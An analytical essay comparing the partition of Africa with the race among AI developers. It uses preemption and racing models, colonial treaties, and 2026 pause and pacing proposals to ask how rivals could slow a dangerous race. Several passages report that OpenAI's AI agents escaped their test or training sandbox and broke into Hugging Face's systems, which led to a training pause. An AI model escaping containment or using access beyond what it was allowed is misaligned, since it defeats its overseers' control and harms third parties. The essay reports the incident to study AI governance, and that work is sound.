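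Both results appear in the worked example if the danger is large enough, for instance if the shared loss is 100*x*, as large as the prize. A power with no rivals would then never claim the territory, because it would lose by doing so at any date. If each of two rivals is confident that the other will never claim it, neither has a reason to move, and both end up with 0. But if each expects the other to claim it, the cancellation works as before. They move in year 8.1, and each loses 66.7.

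With a shared loss of 40*x*, even a power that trusted its rival to wait forever could gain 6 by claiming the territory in year 32. The rival would expect this and move first, so each side would again try to claim the territory before the other. Restraint can last without outside help only if the expected loss from a catastrophe is at least as large as the value of the prize, and each side believes that the other sees it that way.

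Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons points to the same assumption. Tan argues that fear of retaliation deters a nuclear first strike, while fear of catastrophe does not deter the deployment of AGI. But a nuclear war would also devastate both sides. Tan reaches different conclusions about the two cases by assuming that a nuclear power that does not attack can expect peace, while a developer that does not deploy AGI can expect its rival to deploy it.

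Tan's assumption is probably the better one for competing companies, which release new models every few months and have good reason to think that their rivals will not stop. It fits governments less well, at least for superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. A government can't take its rival's next move for granted if it doubts that the rival is even racing towards superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is.

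The disagreement matters most after a serious accident. Tan would expect the race to continue much as before. On Roussel and colleagues' account, the same accident could make a joint pause stable if it frightened both governments and each could tell that the other was frightened.

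## Agreements between rivals

The colonial powers had many chances to fight one another over Africa but never did. They sometimes threatened each other, as at Fashoda, but mostly they bargained. They agreed on some common rules at a conference in Berlin in 1885, and over the next twenty years pairs of governments settled their claims by treaty, often giving up one region to get another.

### The Berlin Conference

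The Berlin Conference grew out of a quarrel over the mouth of the Congo. In February 1884 Britain signed a treaty recognising Portugal's old claim to it, which would have let Portugal tax or block everyone else's trade with the interior. Germany and France rejected the treaty, merchants in Manchester disliked it, and Britain dropped it. Bismarck then brought together delegates from fourteen states, but no African rulers. The delegates first met on 15 November 1884 and signed a General Act on 26 February 1885.

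The signatories promised all nations free trade in the Congo basin and free passage for ships on the Congo and the Niger. They also agreed that a state claiming a new stretch of African coast would notify the others and exercise some real authority there, a rule known as effective occupation.

Leopold gained the most. Around the time of the conference, one government after another recognised his Congo association as a state, largely because he promised to let everyone's merchants in. In April 1884 he had also promised France the first chance to buy the territory if he ever had to sell it. Britain and Germany would rather have Leopold on the Congo than France, so they now had a reason to help him keep the territory.

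The Berlin Conference did not draw most of Africa's borders, although many people believe it did. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024) found that the conference set only the borders of the Congo region, which later agreements revised, and that most others took their final form more than twenty years later.

Historians disagree about whether the conference restrained the partition or hastened it. It gave governments a way to announce a claim without starting a crisis, which probably made war less likely. But it also signalled that land without a European owner was open to any power that occupied and governed it. Leopold sent four expeditions to Katanga partly because his claim on paper looked weak without anyone there. Sybil Crowe, in *The Berlin West African Conference* (1942), thought that earlier writers had exaggerated both effects. The rule on occupation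 covered only new claims on the coast, most of which had already been claimed by 1885.

An agreement can reduce the risk of conflict and still speed up the race. In the worked example, occupying the territory costs 150 today. Suppose 30 of this is the risk of a clash with the other power, and a conference removes it. The first claim then comes in year 3.6 instead of 8.1, because claiming is cheaper and the winner still takes everything. Rules that keep rivals from fighting do not slow them down unless the rules also change what the loser gets.

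### The Anglo-German treaty of 1890

By 1890 British and German agents were racing each other in East Africa. Carl Peters, a German adventurer, had just signed a treaty with the king of Buganda, in what is now Uganda, and British officials feared that Germany would gain control of the sources of the Nile. Lord Salisbury's government held Heligoland, a North Sea island of less than two square kilometres, which Germany wanted much more than Uganda. The island had been British since 1807 and lay close to the mouth of the Elbe and the canal that Germany was digging to the Baltic.

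The two governments signed on 1 July 1890. Their main exchanges were these:

- Britain gave Germany Heligoland.
- Germany accepted a British protectorate over Zanzibar, left Uganda to Britain, and gave up its own protectorate over Witu, on the coast of what is now Kenya.
- Britain undertook to press the Sultan of Zanzibar to sell Germany the mainland coast it was already leasing from him.
- Germany got a strip of land about 450 kilometres long that connected South West Africa to the Zambezi.

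The strip was meant to open a route towards the Indian Ocean, but the Victoria Falls block the river just downstream. Peters's treaty with Buganda became worthless. The agreement between the two governments also covered the border between Cameroon and the British protectorate on the Niger coast. In 1885 they had set this border at a river called the Rio del Rey. They now recorded that no such river existed and drew a provisional line instead.

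France then complained, because Britain and France had jointly promised in 1862 to respect Zanzibar's independence. Salisbury settled with the French in August by recognising their protectorate over Madagascar and a large zone of influence in the Sahara. He joked soon afterwards about "drawing lines upon maps where no white man's foot ever trod".

### What made these bargains possible

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when both lose something in a war. There should nearly always be a way to divide what they are disputing that both would prefer to fighting. He argued that they can fail to agree on one for three reasons: a side may hide how strong or determined it is, it may be unable to convince the other side that it will keep the deal, or the prize may be impossible to split.

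African land posed few of these problems for the Europeans. They could split it at a river or a line of latitude and redraw a bad line later. They placed different values on the same pieces, so both sides could gain from a swap. They could also see fairly easily whether a neighbour had sent soldiers across the line. When two powers wanted the same place, one could take compensation elsewhere, usually in land that belonged to neither of them.

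The 1890 treaty did Britain more harm than Salisbury expected, though. Germany fortified Heligoland and used it as a naval base against Britain in the First World War. Britain might have kept the island had it foreseen this, because a concession that strengthens a rival in a later dispute is harder to make than one that only costs money.

### Free trade in the Congo

In another kind of bargain, the powers let one claimant have the land in the Congo in return for a promise that everyone could trade there freely. The General Act banned import duties for twenty years and forbade any government in the basin to grant a trading monopoly.

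The ban on duties lasted five years. In 1890 the powers agreed that Leopold could charge duties of up to 10 per cent, supposedly to help pay for suppressing the slave trade. He had already declared that all "vacant" land belonged to his state, and in practice this covered nearly all land outside villages and fields. In September 1891 he secretly ordered his officials to secure the ivory and rubber from that land for the state, and he soon handed large areas to companies in which the state held shares.

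Leopold argued that he had not restricted trade, since merchants could buy and sell whatever they liked. But he claimed that the rubber was his property and that Africans had no right to sell it, which left very little to trade.

The General Act provided no court to reject that argument and no penalty for breaking the rules. It provided for an international commission to supervise shipping on the river, but the powers never set one up. When the British government asked the other signatories in 1903 to consider whether Leopold had broken the Act, few showed any interest. France had less reason than most to object, since in 1899 it had divided its own part of the Congo basin among about forty companies with similar privileges.

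A promise to keep a port open can delay a claim if rivals believe it, as in the worked example. But the loser gives up the territory first, and the winner then decides whether to keep the promise.

### What a guaranteed share does

Now suppose that someone can enforce a promise, and that whoever loses the race is sure of a quarter of the prize. The winner pays the whole cost of occupation and keeps 75. In today's terms the winner gets 75*x* − 150*x*² and the loser gets 25*x*. Rivals stop undercutting each other when these are equal:

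75*x* − 150*x*² = 25*x*.

This gives *x* = 1/3, so the first claim comes in year 22, when a power with no rivals would choose to move, instead of year 8.1. Each side gains 8.3, and together they recover the full 16.7 they would have lost by moving early.

Giving the loser a quarter of the prize is enough because it makes winning worth less and losing worth more, which shrinks the gap between them by half of the prize. If the winner had to give the same quarter to people outside the race, winning would be worth 75 and losing nothing, and the rivals would move in year 13.9. The table also shows the case where the territory carries the shared danger from the earlier example, an expected loss of 40*x* to each power, whoever claims it.

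| Who receives a quarter of the prize | First claim | Result for each rival | Result with the shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the winner keeps it all | Year 8.1 | 0 | −26.7 |
| People outside the race | Year 13.9 | 0 | −20 |
| The loser | Year 22 | +8.3 | −5 |

Tan proposes sharing the gains from AGI for this reason. Unlike the shared danger, the loser's share does not cancel out. Tan also works out how large the share must be before the racers stop deploying systems that leave them worse off as a pair. If *I* is the cost of deploying and (1 − *π*)*D* is each side's expected loss from a catastrophe, the loser's share has to be at least

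(1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*).

The required share rises with the danger but never exceeds half. In the worked example it is 40 per cent, which would delay the first claim until year 40.3, when both sides break even.

Sharing too much can cause harmful delay. Without the danger, once the loser gets more than a third, each power would rather let the other pay for the occupation, and the territory might stay unoccupied for a long time. Tan thinks it safer to share too much than too little, because the harm from delay is limited, while the harm from a catastrophe may not be. The harm from delay can still be large. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

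### Making the first mover liable

Tan's other proposal would change the winner's costs by requiring a developer to place a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying AGI. The developer would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The penalty has to come before any catastrophe because courts could hardly collect damages after one that destroyed them.

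Tan calculates that the penalty must equal 2*D*, twice one side's loss from a catastrophe, to make a developer as careful as someone who counted both sides' losses. In the worked example, this adds an expected cost of 80*x* for the winner alone and delays the first claim to year 40.3, the same year as with a 40 per cent share. Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still cause some delay, and the idea suits severe but survivable accidents better. A developer who expected to dominate the world might be willing to pay the penalty.

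In the equations, a developer pays the penalty only if its AI turns out to be unsafe, but under the scheme it pays if the certificate is missing. So if the certifiers pass a dangerous system, its developer keeps the deposit and has as much incentive to hurry as it would without the penalty.

Ordinary liability law is a weaker version of the same idea, since a company pays only after someone it harmed wins in court. Amodei wants to keep it alongside new regulation and would not let a company escape liability merely by following the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that liability is vital, but he doesn't think it is enough on its own.

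### Can a lead in AI be divided?

The profits can be shared fairly easily. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Tan cites this as a way to share the prize, but the proposal was meant to benefit humanity broadly, not the company that came second. It is therefore closer to the middle row of the table than to the last.

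Companies can also own parts of each other. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after that company's reorganisation in October 2025, and Google has a stake in Anthropic, so each earns something if a competitor does well. Both have still kept building their own models quickly. Their stakes may be too small to slow them down, or they may be more afraid of losing something other than money.

AI capability is harder to divide than territory. A colonial power that gave a rival half of Cameroon would have kept the other half, but a developer that gives a rival a copy of its best model loses its whole lead until it builds a better one. The developer could instead sell access to the model without sharing its parameters, but it could then cut the rival off.

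Power is even harder to share, because of Fearon's second problem. If the first developer of superintelligence could dominate everyone, nobody could make it hand over the promised share. Even Leopold, a minor king who depended on the goodwill of much stronger governments, got away with breaking his promise for years. A share is worth much more if the loser holds it before the race ends, for example as chips, equity or a veto over deployment. A promise to share is therefore most believable when AI brings a lot of money but only a modest advantage in power, which is also when a race is least frightening.

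Rivals might instead agree to slow down together, with each keeping its place. Amodei compares this to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. He thinks slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Such an agreement avoids having to divide the prize, but the rivals have to keep renewing it, and whoever is behind has to accept staying behind.

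Economists have begun to model such agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and a disaster would hurt both. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. This result is more hopeful than Tan's, though Fudenberg and Koh also found that slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their models can do.

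### The calls to slow down, September 2026

A security failure at OpenAI started the 2026 attempts at agreement. During the summer, a group of its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cited this incident and early signs that its coming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. The same day, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI released Astra about two weeks later.

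On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered for the government the same day: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports all three statements. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman then told a staff meeting that a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies was possible.

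Amodei's essay, published the same month, set out three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democracies would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

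Anthropic committed only to the first step, letting evaluators in. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. The September calls therefore led both companies to promise access for evaluators, but neither promised to slow down.

### The antitrust suit and the White House accord

American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. Amodei had therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat public support for slowing down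 by the companies' leaders as an illegal agreement.

Despite the suit, each company may still delay its own models. The plaintiffs will have to show an actual agreement, since rivals who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep their colleagues out of talks that might lead to an agreement. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce asked in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Salisbury and his German counterparts could negotiate without this legal risk because no court had authority over them.

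On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

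These are the only dated commitments that cover most of the leading American developers. They concern how a company monitors itself, and a company could meet all of them while training models as fast as before. The auditors might still make a later agreement on speed easier to trust. As for China, the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit anyone's research.

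### Two proposals on 30 November

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic also made two commitments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

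The Straits Times reported that the 14-day wait is an experiment and that Anthropic said it could grow longer. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, could hardly find words for how inadequate the wait seemed to him. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous point, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

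Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research at once to show China that America was serious, then try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work would take. If a year or two is enough, American companies could perhaps slow down for that long by themselves, but if Lifland is right, any adequate agreement must include China.

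OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Greg Brockman want all frontier developers to accept limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure.

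Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. As it stands, the proposal binds nobody, including OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that the company will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

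The same post contains better evidence of restraint. According to Constantin, OpenAI says in the post that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. Tan's argument about shared danger implies that a company in a race should not pause in this way.

But this danger fell partly on OpenAI alone. Another break-in by its own agents would have hurt its reputation and exposed it to lawsuits, and in the worked example, a risk that falls on the first mover does cause delay. OpenAI could also expect to resume before anyone got far ahead. Its pause is encouraging because it shows that a developer can stop temporarily on its own after a fright, but it is weak evidence that developers would stop together for a danger none of them had yet seen.

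Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change the payoffs for winning or losing. None of the commitments made between September and December rewards a company for coming second or penalizes one for rushing.

### At whose expense

An agreement between rivals can harm people outside it, as happened in Witu. Its sultan had accepted German protection in 1885, partly to keep the Sultan of Zanzibar away. In 1890 Germany gave Witu to Britain as part of an exchange for Heligoland. The two countries avoided a quarrel over East Africa in the way diplomats usually hope to, with patience and concessions on both sides. But that September people in Witu killed a group of Germans, and in October a British naval force burned the town.

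A pact among AI developers could be good for people outside it if it gave researchers time to make models safe. But the companies could also use safety talks to keep prices up or newcomers out, as the subscribers suing them fear. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Sharing between the racers slows a race most. In the worked example, giving the loser a quarter leaves the two powers with 8.3 each and the people living in the territory with nothing. Giving those people a quarter is worth 12.5 to them but slows the race less.

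## The number of rivals and the speed of the race

Most of the bargains over Africa were between two governments, which could spend months or years negotiating. An agreement on AI would have to cover at least half a dozen companies and probably two governments, while a different model becomes the most capable every few weeks.

### Rivals in Africa

Seven states took part in the partition, but Britain, France and Germany made most of the moves that the others reacted to. King Leopold of Belgium also made such moves, acting for himself until Belgium took over the Congo in 1908. Portugal mainly defended old claims, Spain took little, and Italy gave up trying to conquer Ethiopia for about forty years after its defeat at Adwa.

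Private adventurers could also pressure a government into claiming territory. Late in 1884 Carl Peters collected treaties in East Africa, although Bismarck's government had refused to support him. He then threatened to sell his claims to Leopold, and in February 1885 Bismarck gave Peters's company an imperial charter. Brazza signed a treaty on the Congo in 1880, and the French parliament ratified it two years later.

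In any one place, though, there were usually only two serious rivals. Germany and Britain competed for the Wouri, Leopold and Rhodes for Katanga, and France and Britain for the upper Nile. The partition was mostly a series of two-sided races, which is one reason the two-player preemption game fits it fairly well.

### Rivals in AI

All the leading AI developers are in the same race. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in front, and Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI have built some of the largest data centres. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. There are many more open-weight developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu in China.

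Computing power is more concentrated by country than this list suggests. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

The leading American companies' models are very close in ability. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index. Nine models set a new record on it between 31 March 2025 and 5 March 2026, an average of six weeks apart, with gaps ranging from 16 to 61 days. OpenAI built seven of them and Google two, and the record passed between the two companies three times. By November 2026 Anthropic held it, with Claude Fable 5.2.

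In late 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered an explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* of how Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Anthropic then caught up because it had been improving slightly faster before either company sped up. On this account, a company can take the lead by adopting a method its rival already has, so no lead is secure for long.

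The best open-weight models come from China, so their lag behind closed models roughly shows how far behind China is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, meaning that a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 4.4 months.

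These figures may make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka also points out that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

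### What a third rival changes

In the winner-takes-all version of the worked example, a third rival changes almost nothing. Competition between two powers already brings the first claim forward to year 8.1, when the winner makes no profit and the loser gets nothing. A third power doesn't bring the claim further forward, because anyone who claimed before year 8.1 would make a loss. Each power's chance of winning falls from one in two to one in three, but its expected profit stays at zero.

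Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached a different conclusion because the teams in their model compete by cutting safety. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

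A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. When *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

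*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or the team chooses full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to make a possible victory safe.

The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2. A *μ* of 2 means that ability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all safety.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
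|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The preemption game gives a different answer because moving sooner costs the winner more money, and two rivals are enough to push the race to the point where the prize only just covers the cost. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, two teams that know nothing about anyone's ability stop cutting safety while winning is still better than losing, so further rivals can push them to cut more.

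Knowledge adds to the danger because a team that knows it is only just ahead has to take risks to keep its lead. When every team's ability is public, the best team always wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Other teams matter only because a larger group is more likely to contain a close second. Two developers a few weeks apart could therefore be more dangerous than seven who are years apart, and the leading American companies seem to be only weeks apart, judging by the record-setting models of 2025 and 2026.

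As an exception, more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters far more than risk-taking. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at one half, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The finding about knowledge is a problem for anyone who wants developers to be more open. When Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures in November, he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. But teams in the model choose their level of safety once and can't make agreements, so the result is a good reason for secrecy only if the rivals would never have agreed to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

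### Races that copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that teams calculate their best choice. In its simulations, 100 players race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever does well. Some always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe players move faster by a factor of *s*, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned.

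What happens depends on how long the race lasts. In a short race, the final prize far outweighs anything the players earn on the way, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, players are reckless and are better off that way as a group.
- If *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), recklessness spreads although everyone would do better if all played safe.
- If *p* is higher still, safe play spreads by itself.

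When unsafe players are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the harmful middle range covers risks from 33 to 78 per cent. Han and colleagues found that this range widens with more teams, because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless player who wins. Applying their condition to five teams instead of two raises the upper limit to about 94 per cent, so safety would spread unaided only if recklessness were almost certain to fail.

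In a long race, the income from ordinary products matters more than the distant prize, and safe players usually do well. Han and colleagues even found that society would gain from more risk-taking when the risk of a setback is small. Developers who expect superintelligence within two years are therefore in quite a different race from those who expect it in 2040, even if they sell the same products.

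In both Armstrong and colleagues' model and this one, more competitors usually mean more danger. Both are weakened by the assumption that safety work slows a developer down, which is true of only some of it. Customers pay for reliable models, and a company whose agents break into other companies' systems may have to stop and repair them, as OpenAI did.

### Why more parties make agreement harder

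If two rivals in the worked example agreed to wait until year 22 and share the gain of 16.7, each would get 8.3. A rival that broke the agreement by claiming slightly early could take nearly all of the gain, about twice its agreed share. With seven rivals, each share would be 2.4, and a rival that cheated would get nearly seven times as much.

Guaranteeing the losers a share also takes more of the prize as the number of rivals grows. With two rivals, giving the loser a quarter of the prize was enough to delay the claim until year 22. The table shows the shares needed for the same delay with more rivals, if the prize is worth 100 and the winner pays the whole cost of occupation.

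| Number of rivals | Share for each loser | Left for the winner | Result for each, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 57.1 | 2.4 |

More rivals also make it harder to trust that everyone will keep a promise to hold back. Every rival has to keep it, because a single developer who goes ahead is enough to cause the disaster that the others gave up their lead to avoid. If each rival is 90 per cent likely to keep the promise, independently of the others, a developer with one rival can be fairly confident, but with six rivals the chance that all of them will keep it is only 53 per cent.

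Each party may also leave enforcement to the others, as most signatories of the Berlin Act did when Britain complained about Leopold in 1903. A bargain between two parties can upset a third, which is why Salisbury had to compensate France after his treaty with Germany.

Extra parties can occasionally help. Britain and Germany accepted Leopold's claim to the Congo partly because he was weak and wasn't France. A neutral country might play a similar role in AI by hosting a shared laboratory or holding the deposits that Tan proposes, but this would not reduce the number of companies that have to keep their word.

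### Companies with a government above them

Each colonial power had authority over its own companies, but no higher authority governed the powers themselves. Germany gave up Peters's claim to Buganda in 1890 without needing his consent. At the start of 1900, Britain took over the Royal Niger Company's territory and compensated the company. A government could end a race among its own subjects whenever it was willing to pay for it, but it needed another government's agreement to end a race between the two of them.

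The rivalry among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is easier to restrain because Congress could impose the same testing rules on all of them, and none would fall behind the others by obeying. Only the rivalry between the United States and China closely resembles the one among the colonial powers.

AI Futures Project's fictional scenario of a four-way race illustrates how the US government might use its power. Three American companies are about a month apart, and the leading Chinese company is over six months behind. The American companies put speed first mainly because they fear one another. Two of them eventually merge. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, an existing law that allows the government to direct private industry for national security, to sell most of the third American company's computing power to the merged one.

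Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers as the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. But merging teams along national lines might also make the remaining rivals more hostile. In their model, with everyone's ability public and *μ* at 2, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 run a 45 per cent risk of disaster, while two teams with an enmity of 1 run a 42 per cent risk. Turning several commercial rivals into two national projects would reduce the risk very little if each project saw the other's success as a catastrophe.

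The American government has so far left the companies largely free to race. In September, Treasury Secretary Bessent said this was because China would not pause. So nobody can settle the race between governments by law, and that race discourages Washington from using its legal power to settle the one between companies. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is hardly racing to superintelligence, Washington could safely use that power.

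### Measures of speed

The partition of Africa lasted about thirty-three years. In 2025, a record on Epoch AI's index lasted 42 days on average, so a company could gain and lose the lead in about the time between Kitchener's arrival at Fashoda and the French order to withdraw, which was 45 days.

Some evidence suggests that AI progress is getting faster still. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models after pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the logarithm of the models' perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is about seven times as fast.

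This doesn't mean the models are improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

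gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the burst may end once that backlog of research is used up. Anthropic's own curve also falls over time, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) showed on 4 December. A similar sudden bend at several companies would be harder to explain by one company's backlog.

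The supply of computing power is easier to measure. Some quantities are growing even faster than the 2.5-fold yearly rise in the power of AI chips sold:

- The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, because newer chips run them much more efficiently.
- The largest AI data centre has doubled in computing power every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI lists sites used by several companies that have held the record.
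- Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, as Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Spending can't grow this fast for long. According to Josh You, Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion, or about $40 billion a year. If that quadrupled each year for two more years, it would reach about $640 billion a year. Costs on that scale would also keep most newcomers out, so the number of frontier developers may fall even while open-weight models make it cheap to follow them.

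### Forecasts of what comes next

METR's study of Anthropic, published in November, suggested that AI was already speeding up the company's research. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A shortage of chips or of time for experiments could prevent that.

Others expect a much longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

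In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come slowly because people and organisations adapt slowly. Hospitals, courts and armies would then have years to adjust to a model that took months to build. The argument is strongest for ordinary uses that need many people's cooperation. It is less reassuring about an AI system that can act without waiting for institutions to adopt it. Developers who don't believe the argument may also race just as hard.

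### The worked example, twenty times faster

In the worked example, the cost of occupation falls by 5 per cent a year. The supply of new computing power grows about eighteen times as fast, so speeding up the example twenty-fold gives a rough idea of the AI race. The rate at which the cost falls and the discount rate are then both 100 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

| | Original | Twenty times faster |
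|---|---|---|
| Two rivals make the first claim | Year 8.1 | Month 4.9 |
| A power with no rivals makes its claim | Year 22 | Month 13.2 |
| Time lost to the race | 13.9 years | 8.3 months |
| Gain lost to the race, in today's terms | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The race wastes exactly as much as before, but it happens sooner, so anyone who wants to stop the waste has months to do it instead of years.

This version speeds up everything, including the discount rate, although people have not become twenty times more impatient. If only the cost falls faster and discounting stays at 5 per cent a year, the rivals still move after about five months. But a power with no rivals would wait about three and a half years and gain 80, because the cost falls so far in that time. Racing would then waste almost five times as much as in the original example. If the cost of moving early includes the danger of deploying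 AI before anyone knows how to control it, rapid progress in safety research would make haste more wasteful in the same way.

### Time for diplomacy

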